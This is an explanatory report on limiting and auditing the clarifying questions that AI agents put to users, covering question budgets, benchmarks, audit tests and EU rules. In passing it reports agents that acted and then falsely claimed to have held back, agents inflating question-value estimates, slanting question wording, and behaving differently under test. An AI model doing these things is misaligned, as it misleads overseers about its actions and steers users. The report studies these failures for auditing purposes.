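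Zhang and colleagues charge one unit for each message that asks something optional, plus two surcharges. A language model acts as judge and rates how easy the message is to read and answer, from r = 0 to 20. It also rates the question's value, from v = 0 to 10. Value is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task depends on it, and the user can supply it. The cost is then

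cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Suppose an agent buying shoes asks, "What size do you take?", and the judge scores the question 16 for readability and 8 for value. The question costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. If the shopper has already asked for black shoes and the agent writes, "Please confirm the colourway attribute for this SKU," the judge's instructions cap the value score at 2 because the question only re-confirms what the shopper said. With scores of 8 for readability and 2 for value, it costs 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 units. Costs range from 1 unit for a perfect question to 3 for the worst possible one.

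To check the formula, two annotators judged which conversation was more tiring in each of 60 pairs that had the same number of questions but different ratings under the formula. Leaving out ties, they chose the one the formula rated as more burdensome 75% of the time. The value score alone matched their judgment 74% of the time, but the number of words in the questions matched it only 57% of the time, which is close to chance. A question's value therefore seems to affect how tiring it is more than its length does.

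The annotators read finished conversations, so they never had to answer a question in the middle of other work. The formula also gives the tenth question the same penalty as the first, and adds no penalty for bad timing or for private details that a question reveals.

### Limits, prices and instructions

The table compares each control with letting the agents ask freely. Reward is the task score out of 100. The last column shows how much of the benefit of asking remained, and its bottom two figures are calculated from the average rewards.

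| Control | Change in attention cost | Change in reward | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of one question | −73% | −7.1 | 49% |
| Limit of two | −52% | −4.0 | 71% |
| Limit of three | −36% | −2.8 | 80% |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | −16% | −2.4 | 83% |
| Value-of-information gate | +4% | −2.0 | 86% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that the limits kept 86% to 94% of the total reward, but this overstates how well the limits worked, because agents that could ask nothing already scored 35.4. Agents that asked freely scored 49.4, and a limit of one question removed about half of that 14-point gain.

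Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how the user weighs attention against reward. The limit of three saved about 1.6 units of attention per task but lowered reward by 2.8 points, so it suits users who would give up more than roughly 1.8 points to save one unit. The limits also changed what the agents asked. Without a limit, 19% of their requests were suggestions, such as offers of further steps. With a limit of one, 94% were clarifying questions.

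The instruction had little effect, perhaps because "sparingly" doesn't specify a number. The failure of the value-of-information gate is more surprising, since it was meant to block questions whose answers would help too little. Before each clarifying question, the model estimated how much the answer would raise its confidence in its best guess about what the customer needed, and the question passed if the increase exceeded 0.27. In a sample of these checks, 82% of the estimates exceeded that threshold. The gate didn't apply to confirmations or suggestions, and in the support tasks it let a question through if the agent had revised it twice and it still hadn't passed.

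A follow-up with three GPT models raised the threshold and blocked every question that didn't meet it. The number of questions fell from 3.4 per task to 1.7, and to 0.4 at a still higher threshold, so a high enough threshold does reduce asking. But these agents earned 4.2 and 3.0 points less than agents under a simple limit that took up the same amount of attention. The gate had approved the wrong questions, and its estimates of the approved questions' value did not correlate with the judge's.

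The likely reason is that the gate, like the certainty-seeking agents in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, rewarded certainty whether or not it would improve the result. Zhang and colleagues say their results apply only to their own adaptation of the method, so other penalties for asking might still work. But the results do show that a penalty is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of what an answer is worth, whereas a limit on questions holds even if that estimate is wrong.

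In 1974 Martin Weitzman studied the same choice for pollution, where a regulator doesn't know exactly what it costs firms to pollute less. He showed that a limit works better than a price if the harm from each extra tonne rises more steeply than the cost of each further cut. The harm from questions is that they tire the person answering. If a traveller answers four questions carefully and clicks through the fifth, a limit of four is better, because an agent that overrates its fifth question will ask it at any moderate price. If each question is only slightly more tiresome than the last, a price is better, because the agent can ask six questions about a complicated trip and none about a simple one.

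### Spending the budget well

Because a limit doesn't help the agent choose which questions to ask, Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that reviews each question before sending it. A second call to the same model compares the question with a word-for-word record of the user's replies and a summary of what the agent has found, then approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it.

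Under the same limits, this review cut the attention cost by a further 13% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. At equal attention cost, it made no detectable difference to reward. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge scored 4 or below, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above. Review without the memory did harm because the model couldn't see what the user had already said. In the phone company's tasks, 36% of GPT-6-Astra's questions about the customer's phone line were repeats when it reviewed them without the memory, compared with 1% when it had the full record.

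The evidence that the questions improved depends partly on which judge rates them. In ratings by a second judge, from another company, the improvement in their value was much smaller and uncertain, though these ratings also matched those of human annotators less often. The effect of review also depends on how forthcoming the customer is. With a limit of one question, review raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when the simulated customers volunteered nothing, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original script, which had them volunteer more.

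Review failed most clearly in the online store, where each shopper had about seven requirements that the opening request left out. The reviewing model often treated the options on a product page as if they were the shopper's preferences. For example, it blocked a question about waist size when the page listed sizes from 28 to 40 but the shopper hadn't given theirs. About 95% of the questions it blocked concerned something the shopper hadn't yet revealed. When Zhang and colleagues required it to give a specific reason for each block, three GPT models gained 5.2 points of reward. The same change seemed to hurt in early tests on the shop's support desk, so it may not work everywhere.

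Without review or limits on their questions, agents learned only 31% of the shoppers' missing requirements, or about two of the seven. They learned 28% with limits alone and 23% with limits and review. Rationing can't solve the problem of missed requirements, because the agents didn't ask the right questions even when they could ask as many as they liked. A developer who looked only at the value of the questions they did ask would not have seen how much they missed.

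### Should every model get the same limit?

Some models get far more from a question than others. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than seven points of reward for each unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. In the phone company's tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and scored 5.5 points more than when it asked none, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points more.

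When a unit of attention was valued at three points of reward, the best limit was three questions for GPT-6-Astra, two for Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, and one for the other five models. Tightening the limit equally for every model would therefore restrict the best askers most. But giving each model its own limit improved the overall balance of reward and attention by only 0.9 points over the best single limit, so a common limit is a reasonable starting point.

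### Learners that need fewer questions over time

A fixed limit on questions per task allows an agent as many questions on the hundredth trip it books for a traveller as on the first, although it should have less to learn by then. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options and can find out how well each choice turned out only by asking, at a fixed cost. It tries to maximize its total reward minus the total cost of asking. For example, an agent that books hotels for a frequent traveller might ask for a rating after each stay.

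The best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a question has the same information in the next round but fewer rounds left to use the answer, so a question that isn't worth asking now won't be worth asking later.

Deciding when to stop is harder. One more rating will rarely change which hotel looks best, so an agent that considers only the next rating will think it worthless and stop too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate m, the number of answers in a row that it would take to change the agent's mind. If c is the cost of each answer, the agent asks when

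c · m < α · (expected loss from settling on the current favourite)

The designer sets α, which makes the agent more or less willing to ask. Suppose α is 1, each rating costs the traveller 1, and four ratings could change the agent's choice. If settling now would lose an expected 0.1 per stay, the agent should ask when 100 stays remain, because the expected loss of 10 is more than the ratings' total cost of 4. With 30 stays left, the expected loss is only 3, so the agent should stop asking.

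The model assumes that answers arrive immediately, that the agent can ask only about what it has just done, and that every question carries the same penalty. It also assumes that each option's average reward never changes, which is doubtful for people. A traveller who develops a bad back may start to care about mattresses, and an agent that had permanently stopped asking would not find out.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that, unlike Krueger and colleagues', can't safely learn by making mistakes. In each round, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's score is the probability that it gets through every round without irreparable harm, which is the product of the probabilities for each round. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds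 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Plaut and colleagues first prove that no method works in general. If the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, so that an answer about one group gives no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks will never have asked about most of the groups, so it has to guess when it meets them.

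Asking less and less is safe under stronger assumptions. Write μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. For some constant L, any two situations x and x′ must satisfy

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The method assumes that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again, and that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn. The agent mostly follows the policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever a situation is too unlike those in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls to zero, and so does the risk it adds to the mentor's own.

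The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly. With T rounds and n features describing each situation, the guaranteed upper limit on that share shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Leaving out the other factors in the formula, the limit over a million rounds is about 10% with one feature, but 72% with ten. The agent may need fewer questions in practice.

The guarantee also requires a mentor who is almost always safe and follows a fixed policy, no matter how often the agent asks. A real mentor may grow careless if asked too often, as Anthropic's testers seemed to, or get out of practice if hardly ever asked.

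### Legal limits on asking

The US government has rationed its own questions for decades. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, which Congress rewrote in 1995, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions must estimate how many hours they will spend answering, invite public comment, and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The agency must also certify that the answers will be useful and that it couldn't reasonably get the information elsewhere, a requirement that resembles the test for an avoidable question. Approval lasts at most three years, and the government generally can't penalize anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a valid approval number.

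A similar estimate would be revealing for AI products. If a developer adds a confirmation that takes ten seconds and users see it a million times a day, users collectively spend about 2,800 hours a day on it. No individual user would notice that total, and a limit on questions per task wouldn't reveal it either.

The Act also shows the weaknesses of this approach. The agency that wants to ask the questions also estimates their burden. Approval can take months, which delays useful questions along with needless ones. The 1995 law set targets for reducing the total hours, but the total rose in the following years, partly because new laws required new forms.

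The European Union is considering a different kind of limit. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that a website whose visitor refuses consent, for instance to cookies, should wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. It cut the proposed wait to four months, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and listed six purposes that would need no consent, so websites wouldn't have to ask about them.

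None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must still adopt a position before it can negotiate with the Council, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date. The wait required by the final law could be longer or shorter, or the rule could be dropped.

A waiting period would suit an agent's offers. If a traveller declines insurance on Monday, the agent shouldn't offer it again on Tuesday. But the agent could offer "cancellation protection" instead and call it a new question. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* raises this difficulty with the European proposal, whose effect depends on how authorities interpret "the same purpose". Alliance Digitale (2026), an industry group, objects that the ban ignores changes in purposes and technology. It also says the ban conflicts with the principle of collecting as little data as possible, presumably because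 a website has to remember who refused.

The first objection has some merit for agents. If forecasters predict a hurricane at the destination, the traveller would probably want to hear about insurance again. A sensible rule would let an agent repeat a question if the facts have changed in a way that could change the answer, and require it to say what has changed.

### Questions outside the limit

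Zhang and colleagues exempted messages that the business's rules required, such as identity checks and confirmations before a change to an order, from their limits. A message that combined a required question with an optional one still counted, so agents couldn't avoid the limits by adding optional questions to required ones. A separate model classified the messages and agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

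Agents under a limit sent about 3.7 exempt messages per task, more than the 2.8 optional questions that agents without a limit asked. If each exempt message also counts as one unit, the savings from limits of one, two and three fall to 38%, 27% and 17%. A company that wants to spare its customers should therefore review its required questions too.

An agent should be allowed to exceed its question limit when a wrong guess could cause serious, irreversible harm, or when it needs permission to spend money or reveal private information. Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result explains the first exemption. Without that exemption, an agent that had used its three questions on seats and meals would have to guess when it met an unfamiliar and dangerous choice. Questions that protect someone's health, such as one about allergies, should also be exempt.

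The developer must also decide what happens when an agent reaches its limit on questions. In Zhang and colleagues' support tasks, an agent that kept asking got a fixed reply telling it to use reasonable defaults and its best judgment. That is fine for choosing a seat, but before buying a non-refundable ticket, the agent should stop and wait for the traveller.

An agent can always describe its question as urgent, so the developer should list the exempt actions in advance and have separate software check each question against the list. If the list contains only irreversible actions, the exemption should rarely apply, because such actions were rare in Anthropic's study.

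### Several agents, one person

A limit on questions per task doesn't protect someone who runs many tasks at once. Five agents allowed three questions each could ask 15 in an afternoon without breaking their limits. Anthropic's staff, whose agents spend much of their time waiting for them, have to sort such requests themselves.

A shared budget would limit how many questions a person gets from all agents combined, and reserve those places for the most valuable questions. Suppose a traveller is willing to answer three questions this afternoon. The booking agent has questions worth 9, 4 and 2, the expenses agent has questions worth 3, 1 and 1, and the coding agent has questions worth 8, 7 and 6. If each agent asks its best question, the answers are worth 9 + 3 + 8 = 20. If a coordinating program picks the best three overall, they are worth 9 + 8 + 7 = 24. Agents could select the same three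 without a coordinator if each asked only questions worth more than 6.5, but someone would have to keep adjusting that minimum as new questions arrived.

Both methods rely on the agents' own estimates. If the developer of the expenses agent rewards it only for finishing claims, the agent may learn to rate every question at 10. The coordinator could correct for this by checking how often answers change what each agent does and giving less weight to the estimates of agents that usually carry on as planned.

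A coordinator can also prevent two agents from asking the same question, but it shouldn't let every agent read every answer. The expenses agent may need the date of the trip, but not information about the traveller's operation. Agents from rival companies are harder to coordinate, since each company gains from its own agent's questions and bears little of the burden they place on the traveller's attention.

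### What can replace a question

A standing rule can replace many questions. Suppose a traveller spends five minutes writing "pay up to 100 extra for a changeable ticket if the trip is to see a client", and this replaces 60 questions that would each have taken ten seconds to answer. The traveller saves five minutes and avoids 60 interruptions. People's circumstances change, so the rule should expire, as approvals do under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The agent should also still ask about cases the traveller didn't foresee.

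Companies may resist standing rules that make it easier for people to refuse them. The European Commission wanted browsers to send people's cookie preferences to websites automatically, so that one setting could replace thousands of pop-ups. PPC Land reported that a compromise text in the Council dropped this signal, and the Council's October position doesn't require it either. The privacy campaign group noyb blamed lobbying by the tracking industry. A travel company that earns commission on insurance would have a similar reason to ask about it on every trip instead of accepting a permanent "no".

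Defaults take even less of the traveller's time, because the agent picks the usual option and says so. They work best when most people would choose the same thing and the traveller can easily change the choice. The agent should record the choice as its own, not as the traveller's preference.

Batching means putting several questions into one message. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 64% of agents' messages contained more than one question when the agents were limited to one message, compared with 53% when they had no limit. In the online store, agents limited to one message kept 93% of the gain from asking, probably because they could ask about size, colour and price together. In the other three areas they kept only 20% to 35%. Many of the useful questions there may depend on what the agent discovers along the way, so it can't ask them all at once.

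An undo option lets the agent act first and correct any mistake later. Even an irreversible action can have one if the agent delays it. An agent that holds each email for ten minutes and shows the traveller a button to cancel it needn't ask before every message. The delay doesn't help if the traveller is in a meeting for those ten minutes, so the agent should still ask before sending anything that could do serious harm.

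## How can an AI's questions be audited?

A company that limits its agent to three questions per trip can count the questions to check that the agent kept to the limit. But to judge whether the questions were worth asking, an auditor needs to know what information the agent had when it asked and what it would have done if the answer had been different.

### What to record

If an agent asks a traveller, "The refundable fare costs 90 more, take it?", and she taps "no", a full log entry would contain six items.

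| Entry | In this case | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knew | The fare rules, and an email saying that Thursday's meeting may move | Whether the question left out anything relevant |
| Whom it asked | The traveller, with her manager copied in | Whether the right person decided, and who else saw the exchange |
| Exact wording | "The refundable fare costs 90 more, take it?" | Whether the wording favoured one answer |
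| Answer | "No" | Whether the agent kept to it |
| Time taken | 1.2 seconds after she opened the message | Whether she could have thought about it |
| What the agent would do after each answer | Buy the refundable ticket after "yes" and the cheap one after "no" | Whether the answer mattered |

Auditors should time a reply from when the person opens the message, because a reply that arrives 15 hours after the question may have taken only a second to write.

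Agents already produce detailed records, but mainly to help developers find faults. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a log that records the agent's request to a booking system but not whether the traveller saw the final fare or the cancellation terms.

### Would another answer have changed anything?

The last row of the table gives the simplest test of a question. If every possible answer leads to the same action, the agent didn't need the question to make its decision. "Window or aisle?" fails this test when only aisle seats are left.

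An auditor can test whether an answer affects what an agent does by copying the agent's state just before the answer arrives, giving each copy a different answer, and watching what each does in a simulated booking system. This is more reliable than asking the agent for its plans, which it may not follow. A language model's behaviour varies between runs, so each answer needs several runs. If the agent books an aisle seat nine times in ten whichever seat the traveller names, her answer has no effect.

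A question can pass the test without being necessary if its answer would only move the traveller from seat 14C to 14D, or if the agent could have found the answer in her profile. A question is necessary if its answer could change the action in a way that matters to the person and the agent couldn't find that answer itself. Auditors should also test related questions as a group, because questions that fail the test separately can matter together. In the earlier example, the flexible fare was right only if the meeting might move and the employer wouldn't pay for changes.

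Requests for consent need a different test. An agent about to spend 900 on a ticket needs the traveller's permission even if it is almost certain she will agree. The auditor should check that a "no" stops the purchase, because otherwise the agent isn't really asking for her consent.

An agent may also ask out of respect. Suppose a doctor has ordered that an elderly woman be moved to another room, and the agent managing her care asks how she feels about it. Her answer won't stop the move, but she may want someone to hear her view. The agent should make clear that the move is settled, so she doesn't think the decision is hers.

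### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well an agent chooses its questions. Precision is the share of its questions that were necessary, and recall is the share of the necessary questions that it asked.

Suppose an auditor examines 20 bookings and finds that 8 lack one detail that only the traveller can supply. The other 12 lack nothing. The agent asked 15 questions, spread over 10 of the bookings, and 6 of them were about a missing detail. Then

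precision = 6 / 15 = 40%

recall = 6 / 8 = 75%

Counting whole tasks can make the same agent look better. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an agent credit if it asks for clarification at any point in a task that needs it. Suppose 8 bookings lack a detail, and the agent asks something in 10 bookings, including 7 of those 8. In one of the 7, it asks about meals when the airport is missing. Counting by task still gives it credit for that booking, so its precision is 7/10, or 70%, and its recall is 7/8, or 88%.

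Twenty tasks are enough to show how the calculations work but too few to compare two agents. With 6 successes out of 8, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 41% to 93%.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested recent agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated people. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the person had left out, 53% concerned one the person had already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. Some of the 53% may have been useful confirmations, but the precision of all 609 as clarifying questions was only 24%. The agents also asked rarely, even in requests for information, where people left out the most. Only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of those sessions.

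*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that use mobile phone apps, found that the agents worded their questions well but often didn't notice when they needed to ask one, so poor phrasing doesn't seem to be the main problem. They did sometimes ask an open question, such as one about colour, without listing the options on the screen, so the person had to look for them.

An agent can also ask the right question and then make poor use of the reply. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) therefore reports how often a question was the right one, and also how often it was right and the agent then got past the obstacle.

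### Tests with planted gaps

Recall is easiest to measure in tests where researchers have created the gaps themselves.

Liu and colleagues' paired tasks, in which one version calls for action and the other for a refusal or a question, also show which kind of mistake a model makes. On average, the 17 models were right on 80.6% of the versions that called for action and 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both got about 59% of the pairs right, but Gemini acted correctly 90.5% of the time and held back correctly 65.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. A company worried about irreversible mistakes would prefer Opus because it less often acts when it should hold back.

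Models did worst when their sources contradicted each other, with 28% of pairs correct, and best when they lacked a tool for the job, with 67%. They were no more likely to hold back when the task would change something, such as deleting a file, than when it only required a report. On tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, Liu and colleagues found that in 74% of failures the agent had received the warning sign from a tool and carried on. More information wouldn't have helped in those cases.

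Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, scored requests for help more directly. They took 300 programming and database tasks and planted three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in total. For example, one task asks for "overcrowded" schools, but nothing the agent can read defines the word. The agent can use a tool to ask questions of a language model playing the part of a person. If a question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the missing detail. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

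The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision P and recall R:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions and fills four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The agent in the 20 bookings would score 52%.

The table gives the results for database tasks. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Precision | Recall |
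|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% |

Most of the gaps became apparent only as the agent worked. When Opus 4.6 had the written request but couldn't look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An auditor who read only the original requests would probably miss many necessary questions too.

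Newer models do far better. In the paper's full results, the best of ten models passed 29% of all tasks. By December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 had reached 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 77.3% in Scale Labs' online ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Changes to the test may explain part of the rise, since Opus 4.6 scores 38% in the ranking and 24% in the paper. But agents can pass hardly any tasks without filling every gap, so recall must have risen sharply. The pass rate doesn't measure how many needless questions the agents asked.

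The scoring also discourages asking several questions at once. Trinh and colleagues count each message towards at most one gap, so an agent that puts four questions in one message can get credit for only one.

### A test for each cost

A necessary question can still push the person toward an answer, reveal a secret or come at a bad time, and precision and recall don't measure any of this. Other fields have tests that an auditor could adapt.

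| Cost | What the auditor does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Changed preferences | Varies the wording and the order of options at random | Answers depend on the version |
| Attention | Plants harmless prompts that look dangerous | People catch fewer of them after many other prompts |
| Disclosure | Plants invented private facts in a test traveller's file | Outsiders can learn or guess them |
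| Responsibility | Asks people what they have just approved | They can't say |
| Interruption | Asks people whether a question was worth stopping for | They often say no |

Survey researchers call the first of these a split-ballot experiment. In one that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of one group of Americans said their country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a similar group said it should forbid them. A company could show half its travellers "office or sea?" and the other half "sea or office?". About 40 people per version would usually be enough to detect a 30-point difference in their answers, but a 5-point difference would take nearly 1,600 per version. The experiment can't show which version is closer to what the travellers wanted.

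An auditor can also check whether the agent slants its questions when it has something to gain. If the agent asks "You'll want to be near the office, won't you?" mostly on days when the seaside hotels are full, it is probably wording the question to get an answer that is easier to act on.

Airport security staff already face planted prompts when software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. When auditing an agent, the auditor should time each planted prompt at random. Otherwise, a lower refusal rate late in the session could partly reflect which people were still taking part, as it could in Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers. Planted prompts also take up people's attention, so there should be few of them.

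To test for disclosure, the auditor can invent a traveller who has had surgery and search the agent's messages for any mention of it. The search would miss a question about grab rails, which hints at the surgery without naming it. The auditor could also show someone the messages sent for two travellers, only one of whom had surgery, and ask which one it was. If they are right much more than half the time, the agent's questions are revealing the surgery.

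An auditor might check comprehension by asking, "What happens to this ticket if your meeting moves?" A traveller who can't answer hasn't knowingly accepted the risk. Checks and ratings also interrupt people, so the auditor should use them on a small random sample of the AI's questions, perhaps one in 50.

The auditor can learn more from what people do without being asked. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording when people inspect an AI's work, interrupt it or reverse it. By this measure, a traveller who leaves the whole trip to the AI but quickly catches a wrong date may be a better overseer than one who approves every step without looking.

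### Where an audit can go wrong

Many of these tests rely on a language model to judge the questions. The judge in HiL-Bench recognized 91% of valid questions when Trinh and colleagues compared it with human annotators. Tasks have an average of 3.8 gaps, so if the judge's errors are independent, an agent that asked every right question once would get all its answers in about 70% of tasks (0.91^3.8), though it could rephrase a question and try again. A judge can also wrongly accept an agent's account of what it did. In 115 of Liu and colleagues' runs, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Checking the record of its actions exposed 98 of these false claims.

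Simulated users introduce their own errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an audit that relied on them could miss problems that affect these groups most. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated person's answers added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted the task, so an agent could ask a good question and still fail because of the reply.

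A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. HiL-Bench tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't find something out, but few customers would say this. A model that recognizes a test might also choose its questions more carefully. To check for these differences, an auditor can apply the changed-action test to a random sample of real sessions. If precision is much lower in those sessions than in the original test, the original test overstates the model's precision in real use.

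Real sessions contain private information, though. The fare entry includes the contents of the traveller's email, and other entries might mention her operation or list everything she refused to share. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends limiting who can see such records, for what purpose and for how long, and extracting only the evidence that a dispute requires. One company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) built a log that identifies the customer organisation but not the individual user. That protects employees, but an auditor couldn't use it to see that one of them had answered 60 questions in a day. The company could count the questions per person itself and give the auditor only those counts.

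### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. An agent that books holidays would normally fall outside these rules. A 2026 amendment delayed the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

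The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person would comply with the article's wording but defeat its purpose.

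*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, while an experiment with planted prompts would show whether anyone presses it in time.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. For most systems, the article doesn't specify entries such as the wording of a question or what the AI would have done after a different answer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs and outputs aren't enough when people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between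 people and AI systems, and who made the final decision.

A technical standard could fill in some of the detail. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that a draft European standard on logging was open for comment until 20 August 2026, and that authorities will be able to request a provider's logs. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months, according to *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), so a traveller who discovered a problem a year later might find the record gone.

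The Act's ban on manipulation isn't limited to high-risk systems, and it has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. But Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the system must also aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A series of questions that led someone with dementia to sign away their savings could meet that standard, but a leading question that sent a traveller to a slightly worse hotel almost certainly wouldn't.

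The amendment delayed only some duties. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that companies still had to start telling customers in August 2026 when they were using a chatbot. This disclosure tells customers that a chatbot is asking the questions, but doesn't explain why it is asking them.

None of these provisions limits how many questions an agent may ask, requires the questions to be necessary, or addresses the combined burden when several companies' agents question the same person. An AI travel agent could ask 40 needless questions a day, and word each one to favour the easiest booking, without breaking the oversight rules. If the worst result was a poor hotel, it would probably not break the ban on manipulation either. Data-protection law would still restrict what the agent could tell the hotel and what the company could keep in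 its log.
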